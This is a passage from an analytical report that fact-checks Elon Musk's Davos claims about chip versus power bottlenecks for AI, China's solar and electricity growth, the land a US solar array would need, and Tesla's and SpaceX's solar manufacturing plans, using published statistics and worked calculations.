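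An AI chip depends on three separate production lines. TSMC makes the processor on silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on a shared base. A shortage of any one leaves the others' output unusable, and the main bottleneck has changed several times.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks and rules out the processors. By March 2026 the processors had become the bottleneck. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argued that the industry had gone from shortages of packaging and data-center power to a shortage of silicon, although they still counted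 power among the major constraints.

Chips were short because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD were all moving their AI chips to TSMC's N3, or 3-nanometre, manufacturing process, which until then had mostly served phones and laptops. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to run the lines at more than 100% of their official capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC couldn't install more machines because it had no clean rooms to put them in. It had finished the building for its second Arizona factory, for example, but did not expect high-volume production there until the second half of 2027.

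Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones to AI would yield about 700,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, or 1.5 million of Google's. Each of those chips would still need memory, which was also scarce. High-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and the version that arrived in 2026 could use nearly four times as much. Rubin also carries 50% more high-bandwidth memory than Nvidia's original Blackwell chips. Together, those changes would roughly double the wafer area needed for each chip's memory (1.5 × 4 ÷ 3 = 2).

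Prices made the memory shortage harder to fix. Manufacturers had a reason to switch production to high-bandwidth memory when it was more profitable than ordinary memory. As ordinary memory became scarce, its profit margins matched or exceeded those on high-bandwidth memory. Chiam and colleagues concluded that AI companies would have to pay more than their contracts specified to get extra supply, probably in the next round of negotiations, for 2027. Weaker sales of phones and computers would help only slightly, because a 10% fall in shipments would free about 3% of the world's memory output.

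The packaging bottleneck eased, partly because other companies could do the work. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* also describes it as loosening in the first half of 2026. TSMC had little reason to expand packaging any faster because there were too few wafers to package.

Orders for chips kept growing all year. Google's main supplier shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter, roughly 65% more than in the second, and in November Epoch AI still said demand exceeded supply. Nvidia's supply commitments, the money it has promised suppliers for future parts and production, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Wheatley's *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (2026) reports that Nvidia also raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year ending in January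 2028 from 70% to 75%. If Nvidia's customers were stockpiling chips they couldn't use, some should have been delaying orders by then. But orders alone can't rule out a power shortage, because companies reserve chips years ahead and may expect to have the electricity in time.

### Delivered but not switched on

The chip surplus Musk predicted would appear as a growing gap between chips delivered and chips in use. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million of these equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The 30 GW estimate implies an average of 1.5 kilowatts each, so the remaining 4 to 8 million would need 6 to 12 GW.

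That figure comes from an assumption about delivery times, not a count of idle chips. Epoch AI treated the number of chips sold one or two quarters earlier as the number running. Some of the remaining chips were in transit, at server factories, or still being connected in data centers. Nvidia can also record a sale before the data center's owner receives the chips. In a market growing this fast, a normal three-month installation time always leaves several gigawatts of chips switched off, even where electricity is plentiful.

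A lengthening delay would be much better evidence. CoreWeave's delay shortened in 2025, but CoreWeave is one company, and its business depends on getting chips running quickly. Nadella's remark remains the clearest statement by a large buyer that it had chips it could not use because it lacked powered buildings. But he made it before 2026 and did not say how many chips were idle, so the number could be a few thousand or a few hundred thousand.

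Rental prices can't show whether chips or electricity were in shorter supply. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen by about 30% that year, and Chiam and colleagues found small clusters sold out at every specialist cloud company they asked. But customers rent chips that are already running, so the price rises whether factories make too few chips or finished chips sit in storage without power.

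### How both shortages can be real

Suppose a second company has the reverse of the earlier example's 1 GW of chips and 0.7 GW of power. Together the two companies have 1.7 GW of each, but 0.3 GW of chips sits idle and 0.3 GW of power goes unused. They could fix this by trading, and because chips are much easier to ship than a substation, it would be sensible to send the spare chips to the site with spare power or rent space for them there. Rivals do make such deals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data center and part of another from SpaceX for up to $15 billion a year.

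As long as some sites have spare power, a local electricity shortage changes where chips go but doesn't leave many of them unused for long. A worldwide surplus of chips can build up only when the sites with power are full. Some chips will sit idle before then, because contracts, export rules and the need to keep tens of thousands of chips close together slow their movement.

A company can also lack chips now and expect to lack power later. It may have a building ready for more computing next month but no chips to put in it, while for 2029 it may be sure of its chips and worried about its grid connection. Power was scarce enough for companies to turn to expensive workarounds such as on-site generation, which can sometimes end a shortage quickly. SpaceX's AI business used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days, as Ostrovsky reported in *What you need to know about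 AI energy use* (2026).

The limit a company names also depends on its audience. A cloud company that TSMC asks about its biggest bottleneck has a strong incentive to answer "TSMC", because it wants more wafers and is competing with rivals for them. Wei had to justify record spending to investors who feared a bubble, and unmet demand for TSMC's chips was a good justification. Nadella was responding to the same fear. Citing a shortage of powered buildings implied that Microsoft had more customers than it could serve, and it put pressure on utilities and regulators. Complaining about chips instead would have strengthened Nvidia's position in the next price negotiation.

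These people may all have been sincere, but their spending is stronger evidence than their statements. In 2026, the largest new commitments were for chips that did not yet exist.

### The verdict on the prediction

By early December 2026, the evidence suggested there was no general surplus of chips outside China. Chip output grew about as fast as Musk had assumed, and the year's chips needed roughly 25 GW of site power. But a similar amount of power seems to have come online, and buyers were still competing for wafers and memory. Musk was right that electricity held back particular companies and sites, but probably wrong that it was the main limit on AI worldwide in 2026.

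Musk's wording allows for a later date, and the grid will be under more strain in 2027. If chip output grows by another 1.88 times, the chips sold that year will need about 47 GW. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together planned to make a little over 40 GW of gas turbines in 2026 for all customers worldwide. But chip output may not grow that fast. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand until about early 2028, and money could also run short. In June, Epoch AI found that five of the largest technology companies were on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to spend more on investment than their operations brought in. Musk's chip surplus therefore requires TSMC and the memory makers to clear their bottlenecks before the power industry does.

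## China's solar buildout and electricity growth

Musk exempted China from his prediction because its electricity supply was growing so fast, mostly thanks to solar power. China builds far more solar than any other country, but in 2025 it installed less than a third of the 1,000 GW he cited.

| | Musk at Davos | China in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar factory capacity | 1,500 GW a year | Over 1,500 GW of wafers, over 1,100 GW of finished panels |
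| Solar installed in the year | Over 1,000 GW | 315 GW |
| Average power from those installations | About 250 GW | About 40 GW |
| Share of average US power use | Half | 8% |

### Factory capacity and installations

Musk's manufacturing figure is right for one stage of production. Factories slice purified silicon into wafers, turn the wafers into cells that generate electricity, and join the cells into panels. At the end of 2025, factories could make over 1,500 GW of wafers, over 1,400 GW of cells and over 1,100 GW of panels a year, according to China Photovoltaic Industry Association figures reported in Zhang (2026), *光伏业“十五五”求变*. Much of this capacity stood idle. China's larger manufacturers made 833 GW of cells in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). That was about 60% of what the industry could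 have made. Companies had expanded faster than demand, and prices at every stage fell by more than 60% in five years.

Musk's figure of 1,000 GW for China's yearly solar installations is wrong. pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) reports that China installed a record 315.07 GW that year, bringing its total to about 1,202 GW, according to the National Energy Administration. IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026 (Fact Sheet)* (2026), from the International Energy Agency's solar research program, puts installations worldwide at about 698 GW. The industry association forecasts that China will install 270 to 320 GW in 2030. Musk may have confused China's yearly additions with its total, or with its capacity to make panels.

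A small part of the gap could come from the two ways of rating a solar farm's capacity. Panels produce direct current (DC), which inverters convert to the alternating current (AC) that the grid uses. Developers usually install more panels than the inverters could handle at full output, because panels rarely reach it. Factory figures count DC panel capacity, but China's official installation figures count AC capacity, as TaiyangNews' *China installed over 315 GW AC new solar PV capacity in 2025* shows. If developers installed 30% more panel capacity than AC capacity, the 315 GW would correspond to about 410 GW of panels, still less than half of Musk's figure.

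### Redoing Musk's division

Musk divided by "four or five" to convert panel capacity into steady power, which implies a capacity factor of 20% to 25%. Large American solar farms reach 24.4%, but Chinese solar has a much lower capacity factor. The National Bureau of Statistics reports that Chinese solar generated 1,173 terawatt-hours in 2025. The calculation of China's capacity factor uses the average of capacity at the start and end of the year, because capacity grew during 2025.

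- average solar output: 1,173 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 134 GW
- average solar capacity: (887 GW + 1,202 GW) ÷ 2 = 1,044 GW
- capacity factor: 134 GW ÷ 1,044 GW = 12.8%
- steady power from 2025's additions: 315 GW × 12.8% = about 40 GW

Musk should have divided installed capacity by about eight to get average power. His result was six times too high because his installation figure was three times too high and his divisor was too small by a factor of two. The growth in solar output gives a similar answer without a capacity factor. Output rose by 39.8% in 2025, or 334 terawatt-hours, which is 38 GW of average power. All of China's solar panels together averaged 134 GW, about a quarter of American electricity use.

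The capacity factor is low partly because many of the panels are on rooftops, where they can't turn to follow the sun as panels do on many American solar farms. SMM's *NEA* (2026) gives a slightly higher official total of 317 GW for 2025, of which 153 GW was distributed solar, the category that includes rooftops. Grid operators also reduce solar farms' output when they have more power than they can use or move, which lowers the factor further.

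Musk also assumed enough batteries to keep the power steady when he gave the 250 GW figure. To supply 40 GW through 14 hours without useful sunlight, China would need 560 gigawatt-hours of storage. At the end of September 2026, China had 435 gigawatt-hours of batteries and other new storage, according to the National Energy Administration's *国家能源局举行新闻发布会 介绍前三季度全国能源形势* (2026). Coal plants and dams supply much of the country's power at night.

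### Why installations fell in 2026

China installed 110.83 GW of solar from January to September 2026, 54% less than a year earlier, according to *Chinas Photovoltaik-Zubau sinkt in den ersten drei Quartalen 2026 um 54 Prozent* (2026). *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026) reports another 12.86 GW for October, which brings the ten-month total to about 124 GW, compared with 252.87 GW in the same months of 2025 (pv magazine, *Chinese PV Industry Brief*, 2025). At China's capacity factor, the new panels will supply about 16 GW on average.

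The main reason is a change in how solar farms earn money. According to Patel (2026) in *Chart*, an analysis for the climate website Carbon Brief, the government used to guarantee them a fixed price. In February 2025 it announced new rules for projects finished after a cut-off date in June. It now guarantees a price, usually a much lower one, for only some of the new capacity, and other projects have to find their own buyers. Developers rushed to beat the deadline, so installations reached 93 GW in May 2025 and then fell to 14 GW in June.

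That rush makes the 2026 figures look worse, but installations were also low in absolute terms, at 9 GW in March and 10 GW in April. In a LinkedIn post that Patel quotes, David Fishman of the Lantau Group, an energy consultancy, said that blaming falling demand for solar was a "major oversimplification". Developers and banks were still working out how to finance projects without a guaranteed income.

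Fishman suggested that China would install perhaps 120 GW in 2026, a total it had already passed by October. The industry association forecast 180 to 240 GW. If China installs as much in November and December as it did in those months of 2025, about 62 GW, the year's total will be 186 GW. That may be too high, because some developers rushed in December 2025 to meet deadlines under an expiring five-year plan.

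### Coal, nuclear and total generation

Solar supplied only a ninth of China's electricity in 2025. The National Bureau of Statistics reports each source's output, which is also shown here as average power.

| Source | Output in 2025 | Average power | Share | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, mostly coal | 6,327 TWh | 722 GW | 60% | −0.7% |
| Hydropower | 1,462 TWh | 167 GW | 14% | +2.5% |
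| Solar | 1,173 TWh | 134 GW | 11% | +39.8% |
| Wind | 1,128 TWh | 129 GW | 11% | +13.1% |
| Nuclear | 485 TWh | 55 GW | 5% | +7.6% |
| Total | 10,575 TWh | 1,207 GW | | +4.8% |

Coal's share of China's electricity generation fell below half for the first time in the first half of 2026 and stood at 49.1% at the end of September. Solar capacity overtook coal capacity in July 2026, according to the National Energy Administration, but coal plants can run day and night. Coverage of the Davos talk sometimes missed this difference between capacity and generation. For example, *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes China as relying primarily on solar power.

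China is burning less coal for electricity but is still building coal plants. Thermal capacity grew by 6.3% in 2025, or about 91 GW, even though thermal output fell. On average, the plants ran at a little under half of capacity. They increasingly serve as a reserve for evenings, cold spells and weeks of little wind. This reserve is expensive, but it is useful to a country that may want to add data centers quickly.

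The figure of 100 GW of nuclear power under construction, which the two transcripts attribute to different speakers, is probably also too high. China had 62 GW of nuclear capacity in service at the end of 2025, only 1.6 GW more than a year earlier. The 100 GW may include both working reactors and those under construction. Musk was right that solar mattered more. Nuclear output grew by 34 terawatt-hours in 2025, a tenth of the increase in solar.

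Musk called China's overall growth in electricity "tremendous". It was 4.8% in 2025, only slightly above the 3% or 4% that he had just dismissed as negligible. But China generates about 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States, so its increase was 56 GW of average power, four times the US increase.

Growth in China's electricity use slowed in 2026. *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉* (Lin, 2026) reports that use rose by 3.9% in the first nine months, and by only 1.6% in the third quarter, when the summer was cooler in eastern and central China and heavy industry needed less power. The industry association, the China Electricity Council, expected growth of 4% to 4.5% for the whole year. That would add 47 to 53 GW of average power, still about four times the American increase. The government plans to have 5,400 GW of total generating capacity by 2030, according to TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*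 (2026), compared with 3,891 GW at the end of 2025.

### Whether China can power its data centers

Yearly averages don't show whether the grid can meet demand on the hottest evening of the year. Engineers measure this with the reserve margin, the percentage by which dependable supply exceeds peak demand. In the summer of 2025, demand peaked at about 1,508 GW, according to the council's annual report, which Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026) reproduces in translation. At the end of that year, China had about 2,050 GW of thermal, hydro and nuclear capacity, 36% more than the peak, or 6% more without any hydropower. The true margin is smaller than 36% because drought, repairs and congested power lines make some of that capacity unavailable.

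Liao (2026), in *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*, reports the council's forecast that dependable capacity would grow by about 100 GW in 2026, roughly as much as peak demand, so the margin would not widen much. The council expected tight supplies in parts of southwestern, central and eastern China in summer, with other provinces covering most of the shortfall. Demand set four new records in the third quarter, but the National Energy Administration reported adequate supplies everywhere, though cooler weather in some regions helped.

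BloombergNEF projects that data centers will account for only 6% of China's growth in electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, compared with 38% in the United States, according to an Asia Times opinion column.

China may already be wasting some of the power data centers need. If grid operators turned away 5% of the country's possible solar output in 2025, the loss would average 7 GW. Data centers' power use worldwide seems to have grown by slightly more than that in 2026, by 8 to 11 GW. But the waste comes in sunny hours and often far from big cities, so data centers can use it only if they move closer, store it or shift their work to midday. China is encouraging them to build dedicated lines to nearby wind and solar farms. By the end of September, 24 provinces had issued rules for these lines and local authorities had approved 12 such lines for computing centers, according to Xinhua's *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势*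 (2026).

Electricity is probably also cheaper in China. The country's three grid companies had revenue of 4.95 trillion yuan in 2025, when customers used 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours. That is about 6.7 US cents a kilowatt-hour, but this is a crude average for all customers, and a data center may pay a very different price. For the 1 GW site in the earlier example, paying 6.7 cents instead of 10 would save about $0.3 billion a year, or 3% of the total cost. Cheap power is therefore a minor advantage, and it is of little use to a company that can't get chips.

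### A shortage of chips instead of power

China is short of AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, though it has changed the rules several times. Epoch AI estimates that China has about 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 and the United States has about 72%. Per unit of that capacity, China generates about 17 times as much electricity as the United States.

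If China also received 10% of the chips sold in 2026, those chips would need about 2.5 GW of site power. Chinese-made chips tend to use more electricity for the same work, but even if they used three times as much, the total would be 7.5 GW, a small part of the roughly 50 GW by which the country's average power use was growing. China has more power than its chips can use, like the company in the earlier example with 1 GW of power and only 0.7 GW of chips.

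Plentiful electricity eases China's chip shortage because a Chinese company can run older or less efficient chips that an American company short of power would rather replace. Better software also helps. The Asia Times column cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models need less computing because they use only part of their network for each query. But companies still need chips, and spare electricity doesn't help factories make more of them.

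Musk was right that China is an exception, but abundant power is only part of the reason. China can also switch on its chips because it has few of them. If it had instead received the American share of 2026's chips, the data centers housing them would have needed about 18 GW, a little over a third of that year's growth in China's average power. China could probably have supplied that, though not easily in the eastern provinces where electricity is already tight at summer peaks.

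## A 100-mile square of solar panels for the United States

A square of solar panels 100 miles on each side would generate less electricity than the United States uses. At the output of typical American solar farms, each side would have to be 124 to 132 miles long, or longer if the square includes roads, fences and buffer land. But even the largest of these squares would cover less than 1% of the country, so Musk was right that the United States has enough room.

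According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Musk called 100 miles "a rough way to think about it" and suggested a small corner of Utah, Nevada or New Mexico, but added that "you wouldn't want it all in one place". A 100-mile square covers 10,000 square miles, which is 12% of Utah.

### How much power an acre produces

The square covers 25,900 square kilometers, or 6.4 million acres. To supply 500 GW, each square meter would have to produce 19.3 watts on average, counting nights and winters.

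Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, measured what real solar farms produce, in a study funded by the US Department of Energy. They traced the outlines of 736 plants on satellite images and compared each plant's area with its yearly output. The sample included 92% of the large American solar plants built from 2007 to 2019. By 2019, the median plant with fixed panels generated 447 megawatt-hours per acre each year, and the median plant with tracking panels, which turn to follow the sun, generated 394. For tracking panels, the conversion is:

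- average power per acre: 394 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 45 kW
- average power per square meter: 45 kW ÷ 4,047 m² = 11.1 W

Tracking the sun raises the output of each panel but not of each acre, because developers have to leave wider gaps between rows to stop them shading one another. Tracking panels typically cover 25% to 40% of the ground beneath an array, compared with 40% to 50% for fixed panels.

Bolinger and Bolinger counted only the land that the arrays and their electrical equipment occupy, but a solar farm usually needs more. At Copper Mountain 3 in Nevada, for example, the arrays fill 945 of the 1,375 leased acres. pv magazine (2025) describes a newer study of 719 plants in the western United States, in which researchers trained a neural network to find the whole site in aerial images, including access roads, fencing and buffer zones. These sites averaged 24.7 watts of capacity per square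 meter. That gives an average output of 6.0 watts per square meter at the national capacity factor of 24.4%, or 7.0 watts at the 28.4% assumed for a sunny site in West Texas in S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026).

| Basis | Average output per square meter | Side of a square for 500 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's claim | 19.3 W | 100 miles |
| Fixed panels, arrays only | 12.6 W | 124 miles |
| Tracking panels, arrays only | 11.1 W | 132 miles |
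| Western plants, whole sites | 6.0–7.0 W | 166–179 miles |

At the two median outputs, Musk's square would supply 288 to 327 GW, around 60% of what the country uses.

### What would make 100 miles enough

Musk's square would generate enough electricity for the United States if each acre produced about 684 megawatt-hours a year. Some desert solar farms may already come close. Copper Mountain 3 can deliver 255 megawatts to the grid. If its capacity factor were also 28.4%, it would generate about 671 megawatt-hours a year per acre of array, but only 461 per acre of leased land. Musk's figure is therefore reasonable for tightly packed arrays in the sunniest parts of the country, excluding the land around them.

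Newer panels also produce more electricity per acre. The Bolinger sample ends before developers widely adopted bifacial panels, which collect light on the back as well as the front. From 2011 to 2019, median output per acre rose by 33% for fixed panels and 25% for tracking panels, even though developers were moving into less sunny regions. If those rates continued, new plants would reach 684 megawatt-hours per acre in about 2031 with fixed panels and about 2039 with tracking panels.

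Musk may also have meant the area of the panels alone, without the gaps between rows. Dividing the measured output by the share of ground that panels cover gives roughly 25 to 44 watts per square meter of panel. Laid edge to edge, enough panels for 500 GW would fit in a square 66 to 88 miles on each side, but they would produce less power because without gaps the rows would shade each other.

None of this changes the conclusion about land much. *The Rise of US Photovoltaics* (2025), listed among Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's publications, found that capacity per acre varies substantially with latitude, how the panels are mounted and the land's previous use, so a single square is only a rough guide. The percentages also understate how hard it is to find the land. The western study found that 38% of its sites had once been cropland, and farmers and neighbors often object to losing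 more of it.

### Nights, winters and spare capacity

The square would produce far more than 500 GW at noon and nothing at midnight. If the country had no other source of power, batteries would have to carry it through the night. Over the same 14 hours as in the example for China, they would need to hold:

500 GW × 14 hours = 7,000 gigawatt-hours

The United States has 215.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries, according to the *Energy Storage Market Outlook* from SEIA, the solar industry's trade association. That is 3% of the requirement and would run the country for 26 minutes. SEIA expects a total of 708 gigawatt-hours by 2030, enough for about 85 minutes.

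Official statistics usually give batteries' power rather than the energy they can hold, which can make the stock look more impressive. Joule Post's *US Battery Storage Capacity Reaches 55.7 GW After 18.2 GW Added* (2026) reports the official total for large batteries at the end of September. At full output, 55.7 GW would meet 11% of average demand, but not for long. EIA's *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026) puts the power of large batteries in mid-2026 at nearly 52 GW, and SEIA's *U.S. Adds 20 GWh of Energy Storage Capacity in Q2* (2026) puts the energy they could hold at 165 gigawatt-hours, enough for a little over three hours at full output. That is long enough to shift midday power to the evening, and owners have little reason to pay for storage that would last until morning.

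S&P Global estimates that a ten-hour battery costs $2,103 per kilowatt, or about $210 per kilowatt-hour of storage. At that price, 7,000 gigawatt-hours would cost about $1.5 trillion, and Tesla would be an obvious supplier.

Storage would also increase the land needed. S&P Global assumes that a battery returns 80% of the energy put into it. If 14 hours of each day's supply passed through batteries, the panels would have to generate about 15% more, and each side of the square would grow to between 132 and 141 miles.

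Seasons are harder to handle than nights because a battery that empties every night earns money about 365 times a year, while one that saves summer power for winter earns money only once. Building extra panels and wasting some of their summer output is usually cheaper. Surplus power can also be used to make hydrogen from water, which is then stored underground until winter. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) argues that storing hydrogen in salt caverns would change the economics of solar data centers, but that requires a site with suitable salt deposits.

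The country would also need spare capacity for hot afternoons, when demand is well above 500 GW, and for cloudy weeks. A single square in the desert would need enormous transmission lines to reach the eastern cities. Spreading the panels out would shorten the lines and make it less likely that clouds covered all of them at once, but many panels would get less sun, so the total area would grow.

A realistic grid would need much less than 7,000 gigawatt-hours of storage, because wind, nuclear plants and dams also produce power at night and demand usually falls after midnight. Musk mentioned batteries when he was talking about China, but did not include them in the 100-mile square.

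### Running one data center on solar

The same problems are easier to price at a single data center. S&P Global compared two ways of powering a hypothetical 627-megawatt data center in West Texas from 2028 without relying on the grid. One was a combined-cycle gas plant. The other was 2,705 megawatts of tracking solar panels with 903 megawatts of ten-hour batteries. Here are the results scaled up to 1 GW.

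| | Solar and batteries | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | 4.3 GW | 1 GW |
| Batteries | 14.4 GWh | none |
| Construction cost | $7.9 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Cost per megawatt-hour | $130 | $61 |
| Yearly cost of electricity | $1.1 billion | $0.5 billion |

The batteries match the simple calculation of 1 GW for 14 hours. They would hold slightly more than the 14.3 gigawatt-hours that SEIA says the whole country installed in the third quarter of 2026. At the median density that Bolinger and Bolinger found for tracking panels, the solar farm would cover about 37 square miles, more than one and a half times the area of Manhattan. An off-grid site needs all of that land close together, so land can be an obstacle for one data center even though the country has plenty.

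S&P Global sized the solar system in this example from average output on the dullest days, so several cloudy days in a row, or snow that stayed on the panels, would leave the data center short of power. It expects the gas plant to be out of service about 9% of the time, mostly for planned maintenance. Neither system's cost includes backup.

Backup generators can replace a lot of panels. Vernon, in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, calculated the cheapest system for a 100-megawatt data center in several sunny cities and found that generators should usually supply about 1% of the year's electricity. Even with them, the site would need 526 megawatts of panels in Yuma, Arizona, 606 in El Paso, Texas, and 851 in San Antonio. The El Paso figure is about 40% higher than S&P Global's for the same region. Some of the gap may come from different ways of rating panels, but much of it probably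 comes from the spare capacity that a calculation from averages leaves out. Vernon estimated the cost in Yuma at about $7,000 per kilowatt of data center after a federal tax credit, compared with about $7,900 for S&P Global's system without one.

Allowing more gas brings the cost down further. The payments company Stripe, the land-search firm Paces and the power developer Scale Microgrids estimated the cost of solar sites with gas backup. A site that got 44% of its energy from solar would cost about the same as one run on gas alone, according to pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024). At 90% solar, it would cost $23 more per megawatt-hour, according to North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*. S&P Global's all-solar system costs $69 more than gas. The two studies made different assumptions,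 but the comparison suggests that the last tenth of the energy is by far the most expensive to supply with solar.

Solar data centers with gas backup don't entirely avoid the shortage of gas turbines. During a long cloudy spell, the generators have to power the whole site, so a data center that is 90% solar may need almost as much gas capacity as one with no panels. But it can use cheap, inefficient engines because they seldom run.

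These estimates all assume a sunny place. *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers* models sites across the continental United States and finds that keeping the whole system on direct current saves an average of 17%, or 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, because the site doesn't need inverters. If 7 cents is 17% of the cost, even the direct-current design costs roughly 34 cents a kilowatt-hour, more than two and a half times S&P Global's figure for West Texas.

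Grid power remains cheaper than on-site power where a developer can get a connection. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) compared nine kinds of on-site power with a grid connection and concluded that "nothing beats the wire". A combined-cycle gas plant could generate power for $47 per megawatt-hour, but a complete site that relied on one would pay about $114, partly because it would still need to pay the utility for standby service.

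### How long it would take to build

Musk's square is good evidence that land will not stop the United States from using much more solar power, but it doesn't show how soon that power could arrive. At a capacity factor of 24.4%, an average of 500 GW requires about 2,050 GW of solar farms. Developers planned to build 43.4 GW in 2026, which PV Tech's *EIA* puts at 60% more than they built in 2025. Those farms would fill a square about 19 miles on each side. At 43.4 GW a year, building 2,050 GW would take 47 years. At the roughly 31 GW a year that the November forecast implied, it would take 66 years.

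Batteries would take even longer. SEIA expects yearly installations to reach 129 gigawatt-hours by 2030. If installations stayed at that level and each battery lasted the 20 years S&P Global assumes, the national stock would level off at about 2,600 gigawatt-hours, because all new batteries would go to replacing old ones. The solar and battery industries are both growing quickly, so these calculations are not forecasts, but that growth depends on factories, tariffs, permits and grid connections.

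An off-grid data center doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. Vernon thought such a system could suit a company that needed power in less than two years. For a 1 GW site, S&P Global's solar system would cost about $0.6 billion a year more than gas, or $3 billion over five years. Everything except electricity costs $8.7 billion a year by the earlier figure, so the owner would also lose about $3 billion if the chips sat idle for four months. Off-grid solar in West Texas could therefore be worth the extra cost if it started more than four months before a gas plant could.

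Few companies have tried it. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* describes an off-grid system that the data-center company Crusoe built with the battery recycler Redwood Materials and the solar company Erthos, but the system was meant for smaller sites. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) said developers prefer gas because large AI customers demand power 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of outages a year. A data center that only trains models could accept more interruptions, since no customers are waiting for its answers. Pausing the 1 GW site for 1% of the year would waste about $87 million of computing, much less than the yearly premium for solar.

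## Tesla's and SpaceX's plans to make solar panels

Musk said at Davos that Tesla and SpaceX would make solar panels in the United States, reaching a rate of 100 GW a year by about January 2029. By early December 2026, each company had plans for a large factory in Texas. SpaceX's factory would make 10 GW of solar cells a year for satellites. Tesla's factory would supply solar farms and rooftops, but Tesla had not committed to the site and did not expect production before 2029.

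### Whose 100 GW

pv magazine USA (2026) interpreted Musk's 100 GW goal as 100 GW for each company, while Construction Dive described a combined goal. StratNews Global's *Tesla Eyes $2.9B China Equipment Deal To Power U.S. Solar Push* supports the first reading. It quotes job postings in which Tesla alone aimed to reach 100 GW of US manufacturing, starting "from raw materials", by the end of 2028. SpaceX's known plans are much smaller. Even a combined 100 GW would be about 240 million ordinary 420-watt panels a year.

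### The steps from silicon to panel

Chemical plants turn raw silicon into polysilicon, which is pure enough for electronics. Furnaces melt the polysilicon and draw it into a single large crystal, called an ingot. Wire saws cut the ingot into wafers thinner than a fingernail. Cell factories then treat each wafer so that light drives a current through it, add a coating that reduces reflection, and print metal contacts on the surface. Module factories wire the cells together and seal them behind glass to make the finished panel, called a module.

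American solar manufacturing is strong in module assembly, the last step, but weak in the middle steps. Electrek's *Tesla files for $10.1B ‘Project Crystal Sun’ solar factory in Texas* (2026) notes that most American solar manufacturers only assemble modules, using cells from Asia. The capacity figures below are approximate. The last column shows what Tesla listed in its July 2026 application for a Texas tax break.

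| Step | US capacity, end of 2025 | Tesla's Texas application |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | Two large producers, which also supply chip makers | Not listed |
| Ingots and wafers | Almost none before 2025 | Listed |
| Cells | About 3 GW a year | Listed |
| Modules | About 60 GW a year | Possible ("and/or assembled solar modules") |

Tesla's plan therefore covers the steps the United States most lacks. It doesn't quite start "from raw materials", because Tesla would have to buy its polysilicon. Another 100 GW of module assembly would add much less, because existing factories can already assemble more panels than Americans install.

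### What the tariffs add

Musk blamed tariffs for making American solar power artificially expensive. In January 2026, a Chinese panel faced several at once:

- a 50% duty on Chinese solar cells and panels, under the trade law known as Section 301
- a 14% "safeguard" duty on cells and panels from most countries
- 20% in emergency tariffs on Chinese goods

Together these come to 84%. A Chinese panel cost roughly 10 cents a watt, so they would have added about 8 cents. The United States also charges antidumping and countervailing duties, which offset unfairly low prices and foreign subsidies and vary by company. It has charged them on Chinese solar cells since 2012. In 2025 it added them for Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, where Chinese companies had built factories to serve American customers.

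Two of the trade barriers ended within weeks of Musk's talk. The safeguard duty reached its eight-year legal limit on February 6, and the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs on February 20. President Trump replaced them with a worldwide tariff under a law that limits it to 150 days. These changes did not affect the 50% duty or the antidumping orders.

Panels are only part of the cost of solar power. The solar farm in S&P Global's West Texas example would cost about $1.13 a watt to build without its batteries. If trade barriers add as much as 20 cents a watt to the price of American panels, removing all the barriers would cut that cost by up to 18%. That would be enough to make some projects worth building, but it would not shorten the wait for a grid connection, which can be five to seven years for a new solar farm.

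The case for the tariffs rests on China's overcapacity. Chinese factories can make far more panels than the world installs. Companies with idle factories will sell at almost any price that covers their materials, and no new American plant could survive at those prices. Once American producers had closed, the country would depend on China for a large part of its new power capacity. Supporters also argue that Chinese panels are cheap partly because of coal power, state subsidies and forced labor in Xinjiang, where much of the world's polysilicon comes from.

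The record only modestly supports this argument. After more than a decade of duties on Chinese cells, American factories could make only about 3 GW a year, largely because importers switched to suppliers in Southeast Asia. The boom in module factories came after 2022, when Congress began paying manufacturers directly.

### Tax credits and the Chinese supply chain

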